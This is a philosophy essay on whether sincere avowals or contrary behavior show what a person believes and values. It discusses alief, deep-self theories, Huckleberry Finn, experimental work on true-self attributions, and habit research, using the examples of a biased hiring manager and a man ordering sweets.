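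Nagel further objects that if only creatures that can reflect on whether appearances are misleading have beliefs, a dog doesn't believe there is food in the basket. Gendler could accept this, but a hungry dog and a full one behave differently toward the basket, which looks like belief combining with desire in the usual way. Nagel also questions Gendler's claim that alief produces action without desire, suggesting that the Skywalk visitor may simply have a very strong desire not to fall, which even the appearance of a drop can trigger.

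In *Alief or Belief?*, Albahari (2014) proposes that philosophers stop looking for a single analysis of all such conflicts. She accepts that alief is a real kind of state but thinks it explains less than Gendler claims. She also suggests that someone with a phobia of heights may need a different description from someone who only hesitates on the glass. Her proposal seems right, because Juliet has little in common with a person trembling on a safe floor.

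The in-between view also has problems. Most philosophers think that one can't know something without believing it. Ben's wife might tell him, "You know the bridge is closed", and she would seem to be right. Schwitzgebel must then either deny that Ben knows this or say that Ben knows something he only partly believes. He says the latter, because he thinks knowing is a capacity and believing is a tendency, and a person can have a capacity that he regularly fails to use. A more general worry is that almost any mixture of behavior is compatible with being in between. The view would lose much of its appeal if people's dispositions turned out to divide neatly, with all the reflective ones on one side and all the automatic ones on the other. "She believes it reflectively but not automatically" would then be simpler and more informative than calling her in-between. Schwitzgebel expects the division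 to be messier, since some of Juliet's quick reactions are egalitarian and some of her deliberate judgments about students are biased.

### Daniel and the flattering view of belief

These philosophers could all agree on everything Juliet would say, do and feel, and still disagree about what she believes. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, argues that where the facts allow more than one way of classifying a case, we should choose the one that serves us best. He opposes *intellectualism*, the view that sincere endorsement is enough, or nearly enough, for belief.

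His main example is Daniel, a thirty-year-old graduate student who sincerely says that low-paid workers deserve at least as much respect as the well paid. Daniel votes accordingly, makes a policy of tipping generously and argues about it with his conservative uncle. But when he tells a man clearing tables at a diner that the work is just as valuable as philosophy, it sounds false to both of them. He steps aside in hallways for people in good suits. If a poorly dressed customer interrupted a well-dressed one in a shop, Daniel would think it rude, but the reverse would hardly bother him. He knows or suspects all this about himself.

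Schwitzgebel argues that belief is one of the most important concepts in philosophy, so we should use the word for the most important thing it could plausibly refer to. He thinks this is how a person lives in general, and that what she would endorse on reflection is only part of it. He suggests calling the reflective part "judgment". If feeling sincere when he says so were enough for Daniel to believe in equal respect, he could find out what he believes without ever looking at how he treats people. Schwitzgebel thinks this standard is too lenient, and that Daniel has to examine his conduct before he can claim the belief. Schwitzgebel includes himself in the criticism, and calls the self-image that intellectualism encourages "noxiously comfortable".

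One good reply from intellectualists is that we can pay as much attention as we like to Daniel's reactions without calling them beliefs, which is roughly what Gendler does with "alief". Schwitzgebel doesn't object to this in principle, but he guesses that philosophers will take conduct more seriously if it affects what counts as belief. He offers no evidence for this prediction.

Another reply to the flattery argument is that Daniel may feel less pressure to change if he only half believes in equal respect, because his condescension then fits his state of mind fairly well. If he fully believes in it, his condescension is a plain failure to live by his own beliefs. Schwitzgebel doubts that many people would excuse themselves this way. He adds that change isn't always desirable. For example, a mother who insists that her underachieving son will soon be a top salesman may be wise to keep planning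 as if he won't.

Gendler, Zimmerman and Karen Jones have also suggested to Schwitzgebel that a gentler approach might work better. Daniel may get angry and stop listening if he is told that he doesn't really believe what he says. He might do more to change if a friend said, "Of course you believe it, but look at how you spoke to that man." Schwitzgebel calls this an empirical question that research on confronting people about prejudice hasn't yet settled. Since his argument is about which way of talking has better effects, good evidence that the gentler way changes more behavior would count directly against him.

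Another reply does not depend on effects. When Daniel notices his condescension, he regards it as a mistake, and he can do so only because he holds that the man at the diner deserves respect. An intellectualist will say that this is what we mean by believing it. Schwitzgebel can say instead that Daniel *judges* it, but then the two descriptions differ in little more than the word. Schwitzgebel admits that the dispute is partly about terminology. His argument gives us a good reason not to infer how Daniel treats people from what Daniel sincerely says, but an intellectualist can accept that and keep the word "belief".

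### From beliefs to values

Schwitzgebel thinks much the same holds for values. He says he values family over work, yet he leaves home early, comes back late, and is more elated by his growing prestige than by his son's successes at school. When he asks himself whether he really believes that family matters more, he answers "kind of". He also warns psychologists about questionnaires on which people report how important power or wealth is to them, because the answers show what people say rather than how they live.

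Some of this dispute about belief also applies to valuing. On Scheffler's account, valuing something involves a belief, emotions and a disposition to treat certain facts as reasons. A person can have some of these and lack others, so there should be in-between cases of valuing too. Other parts of the dispute don't apply so easily.

Gendler's argument from evidence is one of them. Juliet's low expectations of Black students are mistaken if the races are equally intelligent. Tom's craving for sweets isn't mistaken in that way, because he can crave them without taking them to be good for him. Conflicting values are also easier to make sense of than conflicting beliefs. It is at least puzzling to say that Juliet believes both that the races are equal and that they aren't, whereas a man can plainly value both his health and dessert with his wife, even if he sometimes has to choose between them.

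The most important difference is that a value can be a standard. People often fall short of their standards, and holding a standard consists partly in how they respond when they fall short. If a skater says that the ice is thin and then skates across it without a care, that is evidence that he doesn't believe it. Tom's orders count against his valuing a healthier diet, but any regret he feels about them counts in favor. Schwitzgebel partly allows for this by suggesting that heartfelt avowals may earn "half or quarter credit", especially when people feel real guilt about their lapses.

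Daniel may therefore be better described as valuing equal respect than as fully believing that the working poor deserve it. On Schwitzgebel's account, full belief would require respect to come to him fairly naturally. To value equal respect, he needs to care about it, mind when he fails to show it, and treat it as a reason to act. His awkward efforts at the diner are some evidence that he does.

The same is true of Maya. Her instruction to the assistant stated a standard rather than describing how she rates people, so her ratings can't make it false. They show that she is not meeting the standard. To find out whether she holds it, we could look at what she does when someone puts the files side by side and shows her the difference.

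## Which attitudes count as a person's own

Suppose someone lays the files side by side, and Maya is appalled. She rates the applicants again and asks a colleague to check her work from now on. Her response would be good evidence that the standard of fairness is her own, but it would leave open whether the bias is too. She might be a fair-minded person with a bad habit, or she might have two conflicting attitudes that are both her own.

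Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem because it bears on responsibility. If we praise or blame a person for an action, rather than just evaluating the action, it seems that the action has to come from something in her that represents who she is. They call this her deep self, real self or true self. It is supposed to exclude stray thoughts, impulses, compulsions and other things that Faraci and Shoemaker, in *Good Selves, True Selves*, call "psychic junk". On the usual account, an action expresses the deep self only if the deep self causes it and it fits the deep self's values. Maya's draft ratings meet the first condition at most. Her wish to be fair is part of why she reads each file and arrives at a number, but the number doesn't fit that wish. This standard is more demanding than Nosek and Hansen's, on which an association is a person's own if it is in her mind and influences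 her. Philosophers disagree mainly about what the deep self consists of.

### Endorsement and judgment

In a 1971 essay, Harry Frankfurt started from the fact that people have desires about their desires. An addict may crave a drug and wish that the craving would not move her to act. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for a desire that a particular desire lead one to act. Watson (1982) explains in *Free Will* that Frankfurt takes free will to be the capacity to form such volitions and make them effective. Frankfurt calls a creature without such volitions a wanton, and it follows its strongest inclination. Others have drawn from this a theory of the real self, on which a person's desires are most her own when she wants to be moved by them.

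Maya wants her concern for fairness to determine her ratings, so on this theory the concern is hers and the bias is not. She can want this without knowing about the bias. Tom resembles the unwilling addict if, while ordering, he wishes he would not act on his craving. But at nine in the evening he may be happy to act on it, and regret it only the next morning. In that case, by Frankfurt's criterion, the craving is his own in the evening but not the next morning.

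Watson objected that second-order desires are only more desires. Suppose years of advertisements have left Tom wishing that vanity would govern what he eats, and he is ashamed of the wish. It would be odd to think the wish represents him just because it is about another desire. We would have to add that he identifies with it, but identification is what the theory was meant to explain. Watson instead locates the real self in a person's evaluations, meaning judgments about what is worth pursuing. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, treat the two theories as versions of one idea, that a privileged part of the mind can reflect on the rest and govern it.

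The two theories usually lead to the same conclusion about Maya and Tom, but they lead to different conclusions when someone wants to be moved by a desire for something he doesn't think worth having. On his birthday, Tom might judge that he would do better without cake and still want his craving to move him to eat it. Frankfurt could count the eating as Tom's own, whereas Watson would have to count it as contrary to Tom's values.

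Upbringing and conditioning can also shape what a person endorses on reflection, which is a problem for both theories. Watson suggests that the conditioned citizens of *Brave New World* might have perfectly effective second-order volitions, and he admits in a note that the same objection applies to his own theory. Susan Wolf gives the similar case of JoJo, a sadistic dictator's son who grows up to torture people on a whim and decides on reflection that this is the man he wants to be. Wolf concludes that he isn't responsible, because a deep self also has to be sane. Faraci and Shoemaker found that JoJo's childhood reduced how much students blamed him but left most of the blame in place. The students rated his blameworthiness at 4.77 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for a dictator whose upbringing wasn't described.

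Whatever JoJo deserves, his values seem to be his own, regardless of where he got them. So Maya's bias could also be her own, even if she absorbed it from her culture. If it isn't, the reason must be how it fits into her mind now.

### Integration and caring

Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, reject the idea of a privileged part of the mind. Their only criterion is how well an attitude is integrated with the rest of someone's personality. They think the praise or blame she deserves for an action depends on how well integrated the beliefs and desires behind it are. An attitude is well integrated if it is deep and doesn't conflict with other deep attitudes. Integration comes in degrees and doesn't require the person to endorse the attitude.

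On this view, the answer may be different for Tom. Suppose he has loved puddings since childhood, plans holidays around bakeries, and has his best conversations with his wife over dessert. His taste for sweets then fits with nearly everything else in his life except a resolution he made in January, and his dessert orders would express him better than the resolution does. But if he made the resolution after his father developed diabetes, and it has changed how he shops and cooks, then the resolution is also connected to other parts of his life.

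Maya's bias conflicts with her commitment to fairness, and the conflict counts against either one being integrated, so we would have to look at what else supports each. If she is uneasy only when she reads files in a hurry, the bias is fairly isolated. If she also avoids her Black neighbors, readily believes bad stories about Black colleagues and is relieved whenever a white candidate gets the job, the bias is embedded in her life, whatever she sincerely says.

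Chandra Sripada identifies the deep self with what a person cares about. As Rudy-Hiller summarizes the account in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, someone who cares about a thing has desires concerning it for its own sake, is committed to keeping up that motivation if it fades, tends to judge the thing favorably, and has emotions that depend on how it fares. This is close to Scheffler's account of valuing, but it adds the commitment to keep caring, which suggests a test. For example, a virus might take away Tom's taste for sweets. He cares about sweets if he keeps trying chocolate in the hope that the pleasure will return, but if he is relieved, he only craved them. He may also care about his health, since Sripada thinks a deep self can contain conflicting cares.

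If Maya's unease vanished overnight, she would hardly try to get it back. If her concern for fairness began to fade after years of hiring, she would presumably be troubled and try to revive it. So by Sripada's standard, fairness is one of her cares and the bias is not.

Michael Brownstein's notion of caring, in *Implicitness and the Self*, is less demanding. On his account, people care about something if they have lasting ties of motivation and feeling to it, and they can have such ties without knowing it, or while judging that they don't care. Cares of this kind often show in spontaneous actions, as when Wesley Autrey jumped onto subway tracks to protect a man who had fallen during a seizure. People who do such things often report that they "just reacted", but we admire them for it, and Brownstein thinks we are right to. By the same reasoning, if someone addresses the men at a conference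 as "Professor" and the women by their first names, this reflects on him, even if he is horrified when a friend points it out.

Maya's ratings might reflect on her in this way if a lasting tie underlies them. A steady pattern in her ratings over several years would be better evidence of such a tie than her unstable IAT score.

Brownstein does not claim, however, that such actions reveal who someone is deep down. The philosopher Shannon Spaulding asked him how anyone could tell which of a person's conflicting cares is more central, when the situation so strongly influences which one they act on. He answered that we don't need to know which is the "true" person to decide how to treat them. He thinks it matters more whether the person knew, or should have known, about the bias, and what our relationship to them is. This makes the theory easier to defend but limits what we can learn from it about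 Maya. Both her fairness and something behind her ratings could be hers, and Brownstein would not try to say which is more truly so.

### Huckleberry Finn

The best-known test of these theories comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy, helps Jim escape from slavery, although he believes he is wronging Jim's owner by "stealing" Jim. When men come near the raft, Huck keeps them away by letting them think the man on board is his father, sick with smallpox. Philosophers call acting against one's better judgment akrasia. Arpaly and Schroeder call Huck's case *inverse* akrasia because his judgment is mistaken and his action is right.

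Huck does not think that freeing Jim is worth doing, and he wishes that his conscience would win, so his help is not really his own by Watson's criterion or Frankfurt's. He would be like a kleptomaniac whose thefts happened to benefit somebody. Most readers think that Huck is better than his principles, and the other theories can explain why. His concern for Jim runs deep, it fits the rest of his character, and he cares about Jim whether or not he approves of it. Huck's case goes further than that of Kubala's football fan Rafael, because Huck thinks that what he is doing is wrong, while Rafael thought his pastime was only worthless.

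A defender of Watson could answer that Huck has no real judgment in favor of slavery and is only repeating what adults have told him. That may be true of a boy his age. But we would then need a way to tell the evaluations a person really holds from ones they only repeat, and the obvious way is to look at what the person cares about, as the other side recommended.

Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel, particularly its last part, does not support the lessons that Arpaly and others draw from it. The philosophical argument can still hold, because it requires only that a boy like the one they describe is possible. If such a boy is possible, a response that a person does not endorse is sometimes a better guide to his values than his considered opinion.

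Rudy-Hiller reverses the example by imagining that Huck overcomes his deep resistance and hands Jim over because he thinks he ought to. This Huck acts on a judgment he took from others, against everything he cares about, but he still seems to be to blame. If so, people can be responsible for actions that don't express their real selves, and which attitudes are Maya's own is a separate question from what she is responsible for.

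Someone might object that the second Huck must care a little about property, or about what the neighbors think. Rudy-Hiller replies that one can find a care behind nearly any action this way. Even the unwilling addict, the standard example of someone who acts against her real self, cares about pleasure. Similarly, we could always say that Maya's low ratings express a care about feeling at ease in the office, but we learn nothing about her from this unless we say what evidence would count against it.

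He also distinguishes accepting a norm from being in its grip. Someone who has kept kosher since childhood may suddenly realize that the rules mean nothing to her, even though she might have sincerely defended them if asked. So a person's words and behavior can agree with each other without either reflecting what she cares about.

### Whether Maya's bias is hers too

If Huck's sympathy is his own although he rejects it, then an attitude can be someone's own without endorsement. It doesn't follow that every unendorsed reaction is the person's own, since a sneeze, for example, is not. We can therefore attribute the sympathy to Huck without having to attribute the bias to Maya. We have to ask whether her bias has the other features that make us attribute the sympathy to Huck.

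One such feature is that Huck's concern adapts to Jim's circumstances. It leads him to notice danger and invent a lie that will work on those particular men. Maya's bias, as described so far, doesn't adapt in this way. It makes her less accurate about which applicants are good, but it doesn't lead her to take steps to keep Black applicants out.

In *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, Neil Levy calls implicit attitudes "patchy endorsements". They have content, as beliefs do, and play a part in some inferences but not in many others. For example, people's reaction to sugar labeled "not poison" ignored the "not". A second post, *Implicit bias and moral responsibility*, applies the idea to a man who hires a less qualified man over a better qualified woman. Levy grants that control need not be conscious, since a good tennis player adjusts to the surface, the weather and her opponent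 without thinking about it. But the biased man doesn't adjust to the relevant facts in this way, and his choice is sexist precisely because he is insensitive to the woman's better qualifications. Levy concludes that on a theory that ties responsibility to control, the man is not directly responsible for the sexism, though he may have a duty to do something about his bias once he learns of it. In *Am I a racist?*, Levy argues that people whose implicit attitudes conflict with their beliefs should not be called racist, whether racism consists in belief, behavior or feeling.

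Huck's sympathy is patchy in that he never infers from it that slavery is wrong, but it is sensitive to nearly everything that matters for helping Jim. This difference between Huck and Maya doesn't depend on one reaction being kind and the other unfair. Imagine a landlord who sincerely says that all tenants are equal, but who always notices which applicants are Black, finds a new and plausible reason to refuse each one, and sleeps badly when one moves in anyway. His hostility has the same features as Huck's sympathy, so we should count it as his, however sincerely he disowns it.

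Maya might be more like the landlord than she appears. Her ratings could come from something better organized than the implicit attitudes described in the laboratory evidence Levy relies on. We could find out by checking whether she reads some files more suspiciously than others, and whether her reasons for a low score shift from one applicant to the next.

Josh Glasgow agrees with Levy that some biases are not part of the person's true self, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion about responsibility. In *What are we responsible for?*, he argues that on any theory of the true self, people are at least sometimes alienated from their implicit biases. Alienation seems to partly excuse the unwilling addict. Yet many people who discover a bias in themselves don't feel excused at all, and neither do people who say something hurtful that they don't mean. Glasgow's explanation is that whether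 alienation excuses someone depends on how harmful their conduct is.

That explanation is open to doubt. An addict who neglects her children may do far more harm than Maya, yet many people would still treat the addiction as a partial excuse. Perhaps the difference is that a craving is hard to resist, whereas Maya could guard against her bias fairly easily, for example by having someone remove the names from the files. Glasgow could reply that addiction excuses only the drug-taking, not the neglect, and some people will agree.

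Even if harm is not the explanation, Glasgow's main point removes one motive for insisting that the bias is Maya's own. People worry that calling it alien excuses her. If she is responsible for unfair ratings either way, we can deny that the bias is one of her values without excusing the ratings.

### What observers put in the true self

These arguments rely partly on people's intuitions about the cases, and psychologists have studied what produces those intuitions. In *The True Self*, Strohminger, Knobe and Newman review evidence that people think of the true self as morally good by default. People think this about themselves and others, even if they are misanthropes, and they do so in Russia, Singapore, Colombia and the United States. Relatives of dementia patients see more change "deep down" when the disease mainly damages moral capacities than when it mainly damages memory.

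The central experiments are by Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), who found that observers' own values affect what they attribute to another person's true self. One of their three studies concerns a divided man named Mark. In one version he is an evangelical Christian who believes that homosexuality is wrong and coaches others to resist it, but is himself attracted to men. In the other he is a secular humanist who thinks homosexuality perfectly acceptable but has negative feelings about same-sex couples. Faraci and Shoemaker report approximate percentages for two of the answers people gave:

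| Observers | Mark's conflict | Only his feelings are his true self | Both feelings and beliefs are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Attracted to men, believes it wrong | 57 | 30 |
| Liberals | Negative feelings, believes it acceptable | 38 | 43 |
| Conservatives | Attracted to men, believes it wrong | 26 | 42 |
| Conservatives | Negative feelings, believes it acceptable | 68 | 20 |

If we set aside those who chose only the feelings, at most 43 percent of liberals included the belief that homosexuality is wrong, and at most 62 percent included the belief that it is acceptable. Among conservatives, the limits were 74 and 32 percent. Neither group consistently favored belief or feeling, but both were more likely to include a belief they shared.

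*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) uses stories closer to Maya's. One man believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull toward discrimination, acts on it, and wishes he didn't. Another, loosely based on Huck, believes in advancing his own race but feels and sometimes follows a pull toward equality. People tend to say that the first man does not value discrimination and that the second does value equality, which matches many philosophers' verdicts on Maya and Huck. But the two stories have almost the same structure and differ mainly in whether the man is pulled toward something good or something bad.

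### The replication of 2025

In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated two of the three original studies, leaving out the one about Mark. They had 803 American participants, compared with 130 and 201 in the originals, and reviewers approved their plan before data collection began. The stories described someone whose behavior or thinking had changed.

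In Study 1, participants read about four changes for the better, four for the worse and four neutral ones, such as a change in the kind of computer someone preferred. They said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" learned from society or other people, or from neither. On average they chose the true self for 2.72 of the four good changes, 2.14 of the four bad ones and 1.46 of the four neutral ones. The effect remained but was smaller than before. Partial eta squared, which expresses an effect as a share of the variation that other factors in the analysis don't explain, fell from .39 to .20 for these choices and from .33 to .22 for ratings on a nine-point scale.

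Results varied a lot between stories. In a story about alcoholism, about 65 percent of people attributed a change for the better to the true self, and only 35 percent attributed a change for the worse to it. A story about how someone treated a romantic partner showed no clear difference on this question. The result was reversed for a story about a boss, where 59 percent thought that turning into a bad boss revealed the true self, compared with 44 percent for turning into a good one. Perhaps people believe that power reveals what someone is really like. On the rating scale, the partner and boss stories both showed the predicted effect, though weakly.

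Participants also did not regard bad changes as more superficial than good ones. When they rated from 0 to 100 how far each change reflected the surface self, good changes averaged 47.4 and bad ones 47.6. They attributed slightly more than half of the bad changes to the true self, so it would be an exaggeration to say that people place everything bad outside it.

Study 2 used changes toward liberal positions, such as no longer denying global warming, and toward conservative ones, such as moving from atheism to religion. The effect grew from .04 to .35. Liberals' true-self ratings averaged 6.11 for the liberal changes and 4.89 for the conservative ones, while conservatives' ratings averaged 5.57 and 6.63. Lee and Feldman let people call themselves independent or "other" instead of making them choose a side, which may have made the two political groups more distinct.

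One reviewer, whose comments appear with Chambers (2025), *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*, objected to the plan to exclude careless participants only if the hypotheses failed, but Lee and Feldman report that excluding them made no difference. A more important limit is that the people in these stories change over time, whereas Maya, Tom and Mark are divided at a single time. The replication makes the results about Mark more believable but does not confirm them.

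Faraci and Shoemaker offer a rival explanation. In their experiment's scenario, a white man spits on a Black man who has fallen in the street. Participants blamed him less if he had grown up on an isolated island where everyone taught him racism (5.4 out of 7) than if he had learned to respect everyone and chosen racism later (6.68). In other versions, he goes against his beliefs and helps the man up, and participants praised the islander more than the man who chose racism (5.40 against 4.28). Ratings of whether the act expressed his true self showed the same pattern. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when an outside cause for bad conduct is readily available. If so, observers who excuse Maya may be thinking of the culture she grew up in. Researchers could test this directly by checking whether those observers are harsher toward a manager who has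 the same bias but no such background.

### Heroin and a choice of major

Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, uses such findings to argue against theories like Frankfurt's. In one case, Sandra is addicted to heroin and wishes she could stop craving it. Many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self, and philosophers have usually said this is because she rejects it. In Knobe's reversed case, Sandra has a visceral aversion to heroin but wishes she didn't, because her friends all use it and she wants to fit in. She rejects the aversion just as firmly, yet people tend to regard it as part of her true self. Knobe concludes that the intuition about the addict has to do with heroin being bad and nothing to do with what she endorses.

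Knobe isolates the effect of endorsement with a case in which neither desire is morally better. Sandra is a student choosing between majors A and B. She longs to study A and stays up at night reading about it, but whenever she reflects, she concludes that this is a mistake and she ought to focus on B. According to Knobe, most people think the desire for A comes from her true self. If anything, endorsing a desire seems to make people less likely to attribute it to the true self. He suspects that philosophers linked endorsement with the true self because the desires people reject are usually bad.

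Knobe's post gives no figures for the choice of major, but the result fits a general tendency, reported by Strohminger and colleagues, to see feelings as closer to the self than cool thoughts. It is less clear what the result shows about endorsement. A student who reads about A until late and fills her journal with it shows lasting interest and emotion, so Sripada would say that she cares about A, and Arpaly and Schroeder could say that her interest is well integrated. People might be responding to her interest and emotion rather than to the mere lack of endorsement. A better test would use a neutral urge with little interest or emotion behind it, such as an urge to check the weather every ten minutes. If people also placed that urge in Sandra's true self, they would be favoring unreflective urges as such.

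### What the experiments undermine

Deep-self theorists usually assume that whether an attitude is someone's own depends on her psychology and not on whether the attitude is good. But observers evidently let their view of whether an attitude is good affect whether they count it as hers. If people exclude the addict's craving because they disapprove of heroin, their reaction is no evidence for Frankfurt, since they would have had it even if he were wrong. Intuitions about Huck, the other side's favorite example, have the same problem, because nearly everyone now approves of helping Jim. The experiments weaken the best-known intuition on each side, so they do little to settle the dispute.

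They don't refute the theories, which have other support. Watson's complaint that second-order desires have no special authority doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of heroin. An integrated attitude should also last longer and affect conduct in more kinds of situation than an isolated one, and we can check that without consulting intuitions about true selves. Levy also advises against relying on intuitions, but for a different reason. He thinks they evolved to track beliefs and desires, and so are unreliable when the cause of an action is an implicit attitude. He advises choosing a theory of responsibility on other grounds, applying it mechanically to biased people, and accepting the result even if it seems wrong.

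One could instead agree with the observers that the true self is good. Liberals and conservatives would then disagree about Mark because they disagree about morality, and whoever is right about morality would be right about him. This view is coherent, but it implies that JoJo values kindness deep down, whatever he does, thinks or feels. We would have to study ethics to learn what someone values, and would need to know almost nothing about the person.

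A confident verdict about someone's "real" values may therefore reflect a good deal about the person who gives it, and an AI system that learned from such verdicts could acquire the same bias. Strohminger and colleagues report that people favor positive traits even when these have nothing to do with morality, so the bias could also affect judgments about Tom. Someone who values health may believe that his resolution is the real Tom, while someone who values enjoying food may be sure it is his sweet tooth.

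We can guard against this to some extent by swapping the good and bad sides of a case. For example, a manager named Rolf might sincerely tell his assistant to favor white applicants, while his own ratings come out fair. Many people would conclude that Rolf values fairness deep down. If they also deny that Maya's bias is hers, they should be able to name a difference between the cases other than their own preference for fairness. If Rolf keeps warming to whoever is good at the job, there is such a difference, because his ratings respond to merit as Huck's help responds to Jim's needs. But if his ratings are fair only because he is lazy and gives everyone a seven, then fairness isn't his value, just as the bias isn't Maya's.

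## Whether contrary behavior defeats a commitment

Suppose Maya's bias is only a bad habit and no part of her values. A skeptic can still doubt that fairness is one of them. The same doubt applies to Tom's commitment to eating less sugar. The skeptic argues as follows:

1. The person repeatedly reacts against the avowed value.
2. Such reactions show what a person values.
3. Where reactions and avowals conflict, the reactions are better evidence.
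4. So the person does not really hold the avowed value.

Philosophers say that a justification is defeated when new evidence removes it. We are normally justified in believing a sincere avowal, and the skeptic thinks that enough contrary behavior defeats this justification, even if nobody is lying.

The conclusion does not follow, because values can compete. Even if Tom's orders show that he values sweets, he may still value eating fewer of them. To reach the conclusion, the skeptic has to claim that the orders show he gives his health little or no weight. That claim is stronger than the one premise 2 seems to make, and harder to defend.

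### What counts as reacting against a value

Tom is a harder case for premise 1 than he seems, because he avowed only eating *less* sugar. If he used to order sweets every night and now orders them five nights a week, he is partly keeping his word. Health psychologists have the same problem when they compare what people intend with what they do. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the cross-section*, explain that an intention and the behavior should match in target, action, context and time. Researchers often ignore this rule by asking people whether they are committed to regular physical activity, then counting their minutes of moderate or vigorous exercise per week. The mismatch between the two measures can look like a failure of will.

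Intentions also change from day to day. Jekauc and colleagues cite a study in which about half the variance in people's intentions to exercise was within persons, meaning that the same person's intentions were stronger on some days than on others. In a later study, the share was 71 percent. If Tom's intentions vary that much, some of his orders come on evenings when he had no plan to abstain, such as his wife's birthday. Those orders go against his value only if that value requires him to abstain every night.

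The best defense of premise 1 is that it concerns the whole record. One order or one low rating proves little, but a year of them is hard to explain away as a series of exceptions. This defense works better for Maya than for Tom, because her standard allows no exceptions.

### Lunging for pizza

Some quick reactions clearly show what people value, as premise 2 requires. Reis-Dennis and Yao, in *‘I Love Women’*, mention a teenager who lunges for a slice of pizza, a father who grimaces when his child skins her knee, and a classical pianist who associates Muzak with everything bad. They all react without stopping to think, yet each reaction expresses a love, a concern or a conviction. If a father said he adored his daughter but never winced when she fell, we might start to doubt him.

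But all three people would readily report the same attitude if asked. The examples show that a reaction can express an attitude the person avows, whereas the skeptic needs reactions that overrule an avowal. Huckleberry Finn's sympathy for Jim is one, since it is a better guide to his values than his principles are. So premise 2 is true of some reactions. To use it against Tom, the skeptic has to show that Tom's orders resemble Huck's sympathy. The main reason to doubt this is that much of what people do at home in the evening is habit.

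Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006), in *Habits a repeat performance*, describe a habit as a disposition to respond in a particular way, activated automatically by context cues that were present when the person responded that way before. A habit can start an action without any intention, and the action then finishes with little conscious control. Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005), in *Changing circumstances disrupting habits*, cite a diary study in which people did 47 percent of their daily activities almost every day and usually in the same place.

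Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, asked 105 people in Britain and Australia about their current activity six times a day for a week. Habit started 65 percent of the activities, and 76 percent matched the person's intentions. The University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025), a press release about the same research, adds that 46 percent were both. These figures imply that about 29 percent of the activities started by habit did not match the person's intentions (19 out of 65), compared with about 14 percent of the rest (5 out of 35). Habitual activities therefore mostly match people's intentions, but they fail to match about twice as often as other activities do. The data are self-reports, and people asked whether they intend what they are doing may be inclined to say yes.

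A habit partly reflects earlier choices. Tom may have started ordering sweets at nine o'clock back when he saw nothing wrong with it. The sofa, the hour and the app on his phone now prompt the order, whatever he has decided since. His orders would then be poor evidence of what he values now, though good evidence of what he once wanted.

A habit like this doesn't disappear when someone resolves to drop it. *From daily diaries to flexible curves* describes a randomized trial by Edgren, Baretta and Inauen (2026) on unhealthy snacking at home. Participants used an app to report each day how strong the habit was. Some received strategies for weakening it, and half of these also got points and a picture of a trophy when they logged a temptation and reported resisting it. The habit weakened over time, and during the first week it weakened faster in the groups with strategies than in the control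 group. The researchers found no evidence that one strategy worked better than another, or that the rewards helped. The course of the decline differed markedly from person to person, so two equally determined people could have very different records after a month. The trial did not establish how much of people's snacking was due to the habit, and the researchers consider this an open question for unwanted habits generally.

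### Seven explanations of a lapse

Habit is one of several explanations that the skeptic has to rule out.

| Explanation | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Insincerity | The person states the value only to people who can reward or punish him |
| Habit | The lapses become rare when the time, place or app changes |
| Craving | He puts off ordering, bargains with himself, and is relieved when the shop is closed |
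| A competing value | He defends the order the next morning and would plan it again |
| Ignorance of the effect | The behavior changes once someone shows him the pattern |
| A changed mind | He stops avowing the value, or drops the plans he made for it |
| Noise | The pattern fades as the record gets longer |

Of the explanations, only insincerity and a changed mind imply that the person doesn't hold the value. An insincere statement was never an avowal, so the skeptic has no avowal to defeat. The explanations can also combine. Tom's habit of ordering dessert might have begun with a craving, and on Fridays he might order it because he and his wife talk over dessert.

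Ignorance can hardly explain Tom's orders, but it is the first explanation to check for Maya, by showing her the files side by side. Noise is also more likely in her case. If she has rated only a dozen Black applicants, two or three weak interviews could produce a gap that would disappear over a hundred files.

Regret helps to separate a craving from a competing value, but it is easy to feel, and Tom may only regret the money or the stomachache. His regret counts in favor of his commitment only if he is sorry that he fell short of it. Some evidence from research on exercise links regret to following through. According to Rhodes, Cox and Sayar (2022), in *What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap?*, people act on their intentions more reliably when the intentions are stable and conflict little with other goals, and when they expect to regret failing. These studies concern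 regret that people anticipate before they act, so they don't show whether feeling sorry the next morning predicts anything.

Effort is better evidence than regret because it requires some sacrifice, and precommitment is often better still. If Tom deletes the delivery app on Sunday afternoon, when he isn't hungry, he acts against his own later wishes, which is hard to explain unless he gives his avowed value some weight. The absence of precommitment proves much less, since many committed people never think of it.

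### How much one lapse counts

We can make the skeptic's argument more precise by treating each lapse as evidence. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that, before looking at his orders, we are 80 percent confident that Tom is committed to eating less sugar. Suppose also that people who are committed in his way lapse on 60 percent of nights and people who aren't lapse on 80 percent. After one lapse, the probability that he is committed is

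(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.75.

The drop is small because committed people also lapse often. The odds that Tom is committed start at 4 to 1, and each lapse multiplies them by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. After five independent lapses, the odds are 4 × 0.75⁵, or about 0.95 to 1, which is a probability of about 49 percent. This seems to support the skeptic, since five lapses are enough to undo a fairly confident judgment that Tom is committed.

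But if the five lapses were spread over a week, we also have to count the two nights when Tom abstained. A night without sweets is twice as likely if he is committed (40 percent against 20), so each one doubles the odds that he is. With five lapses and two abstentions, the probability is 79 percent, almost exactly where it began. People who notice only the lapses, as a disappointed spouse might, will become skeptical much too quickly.

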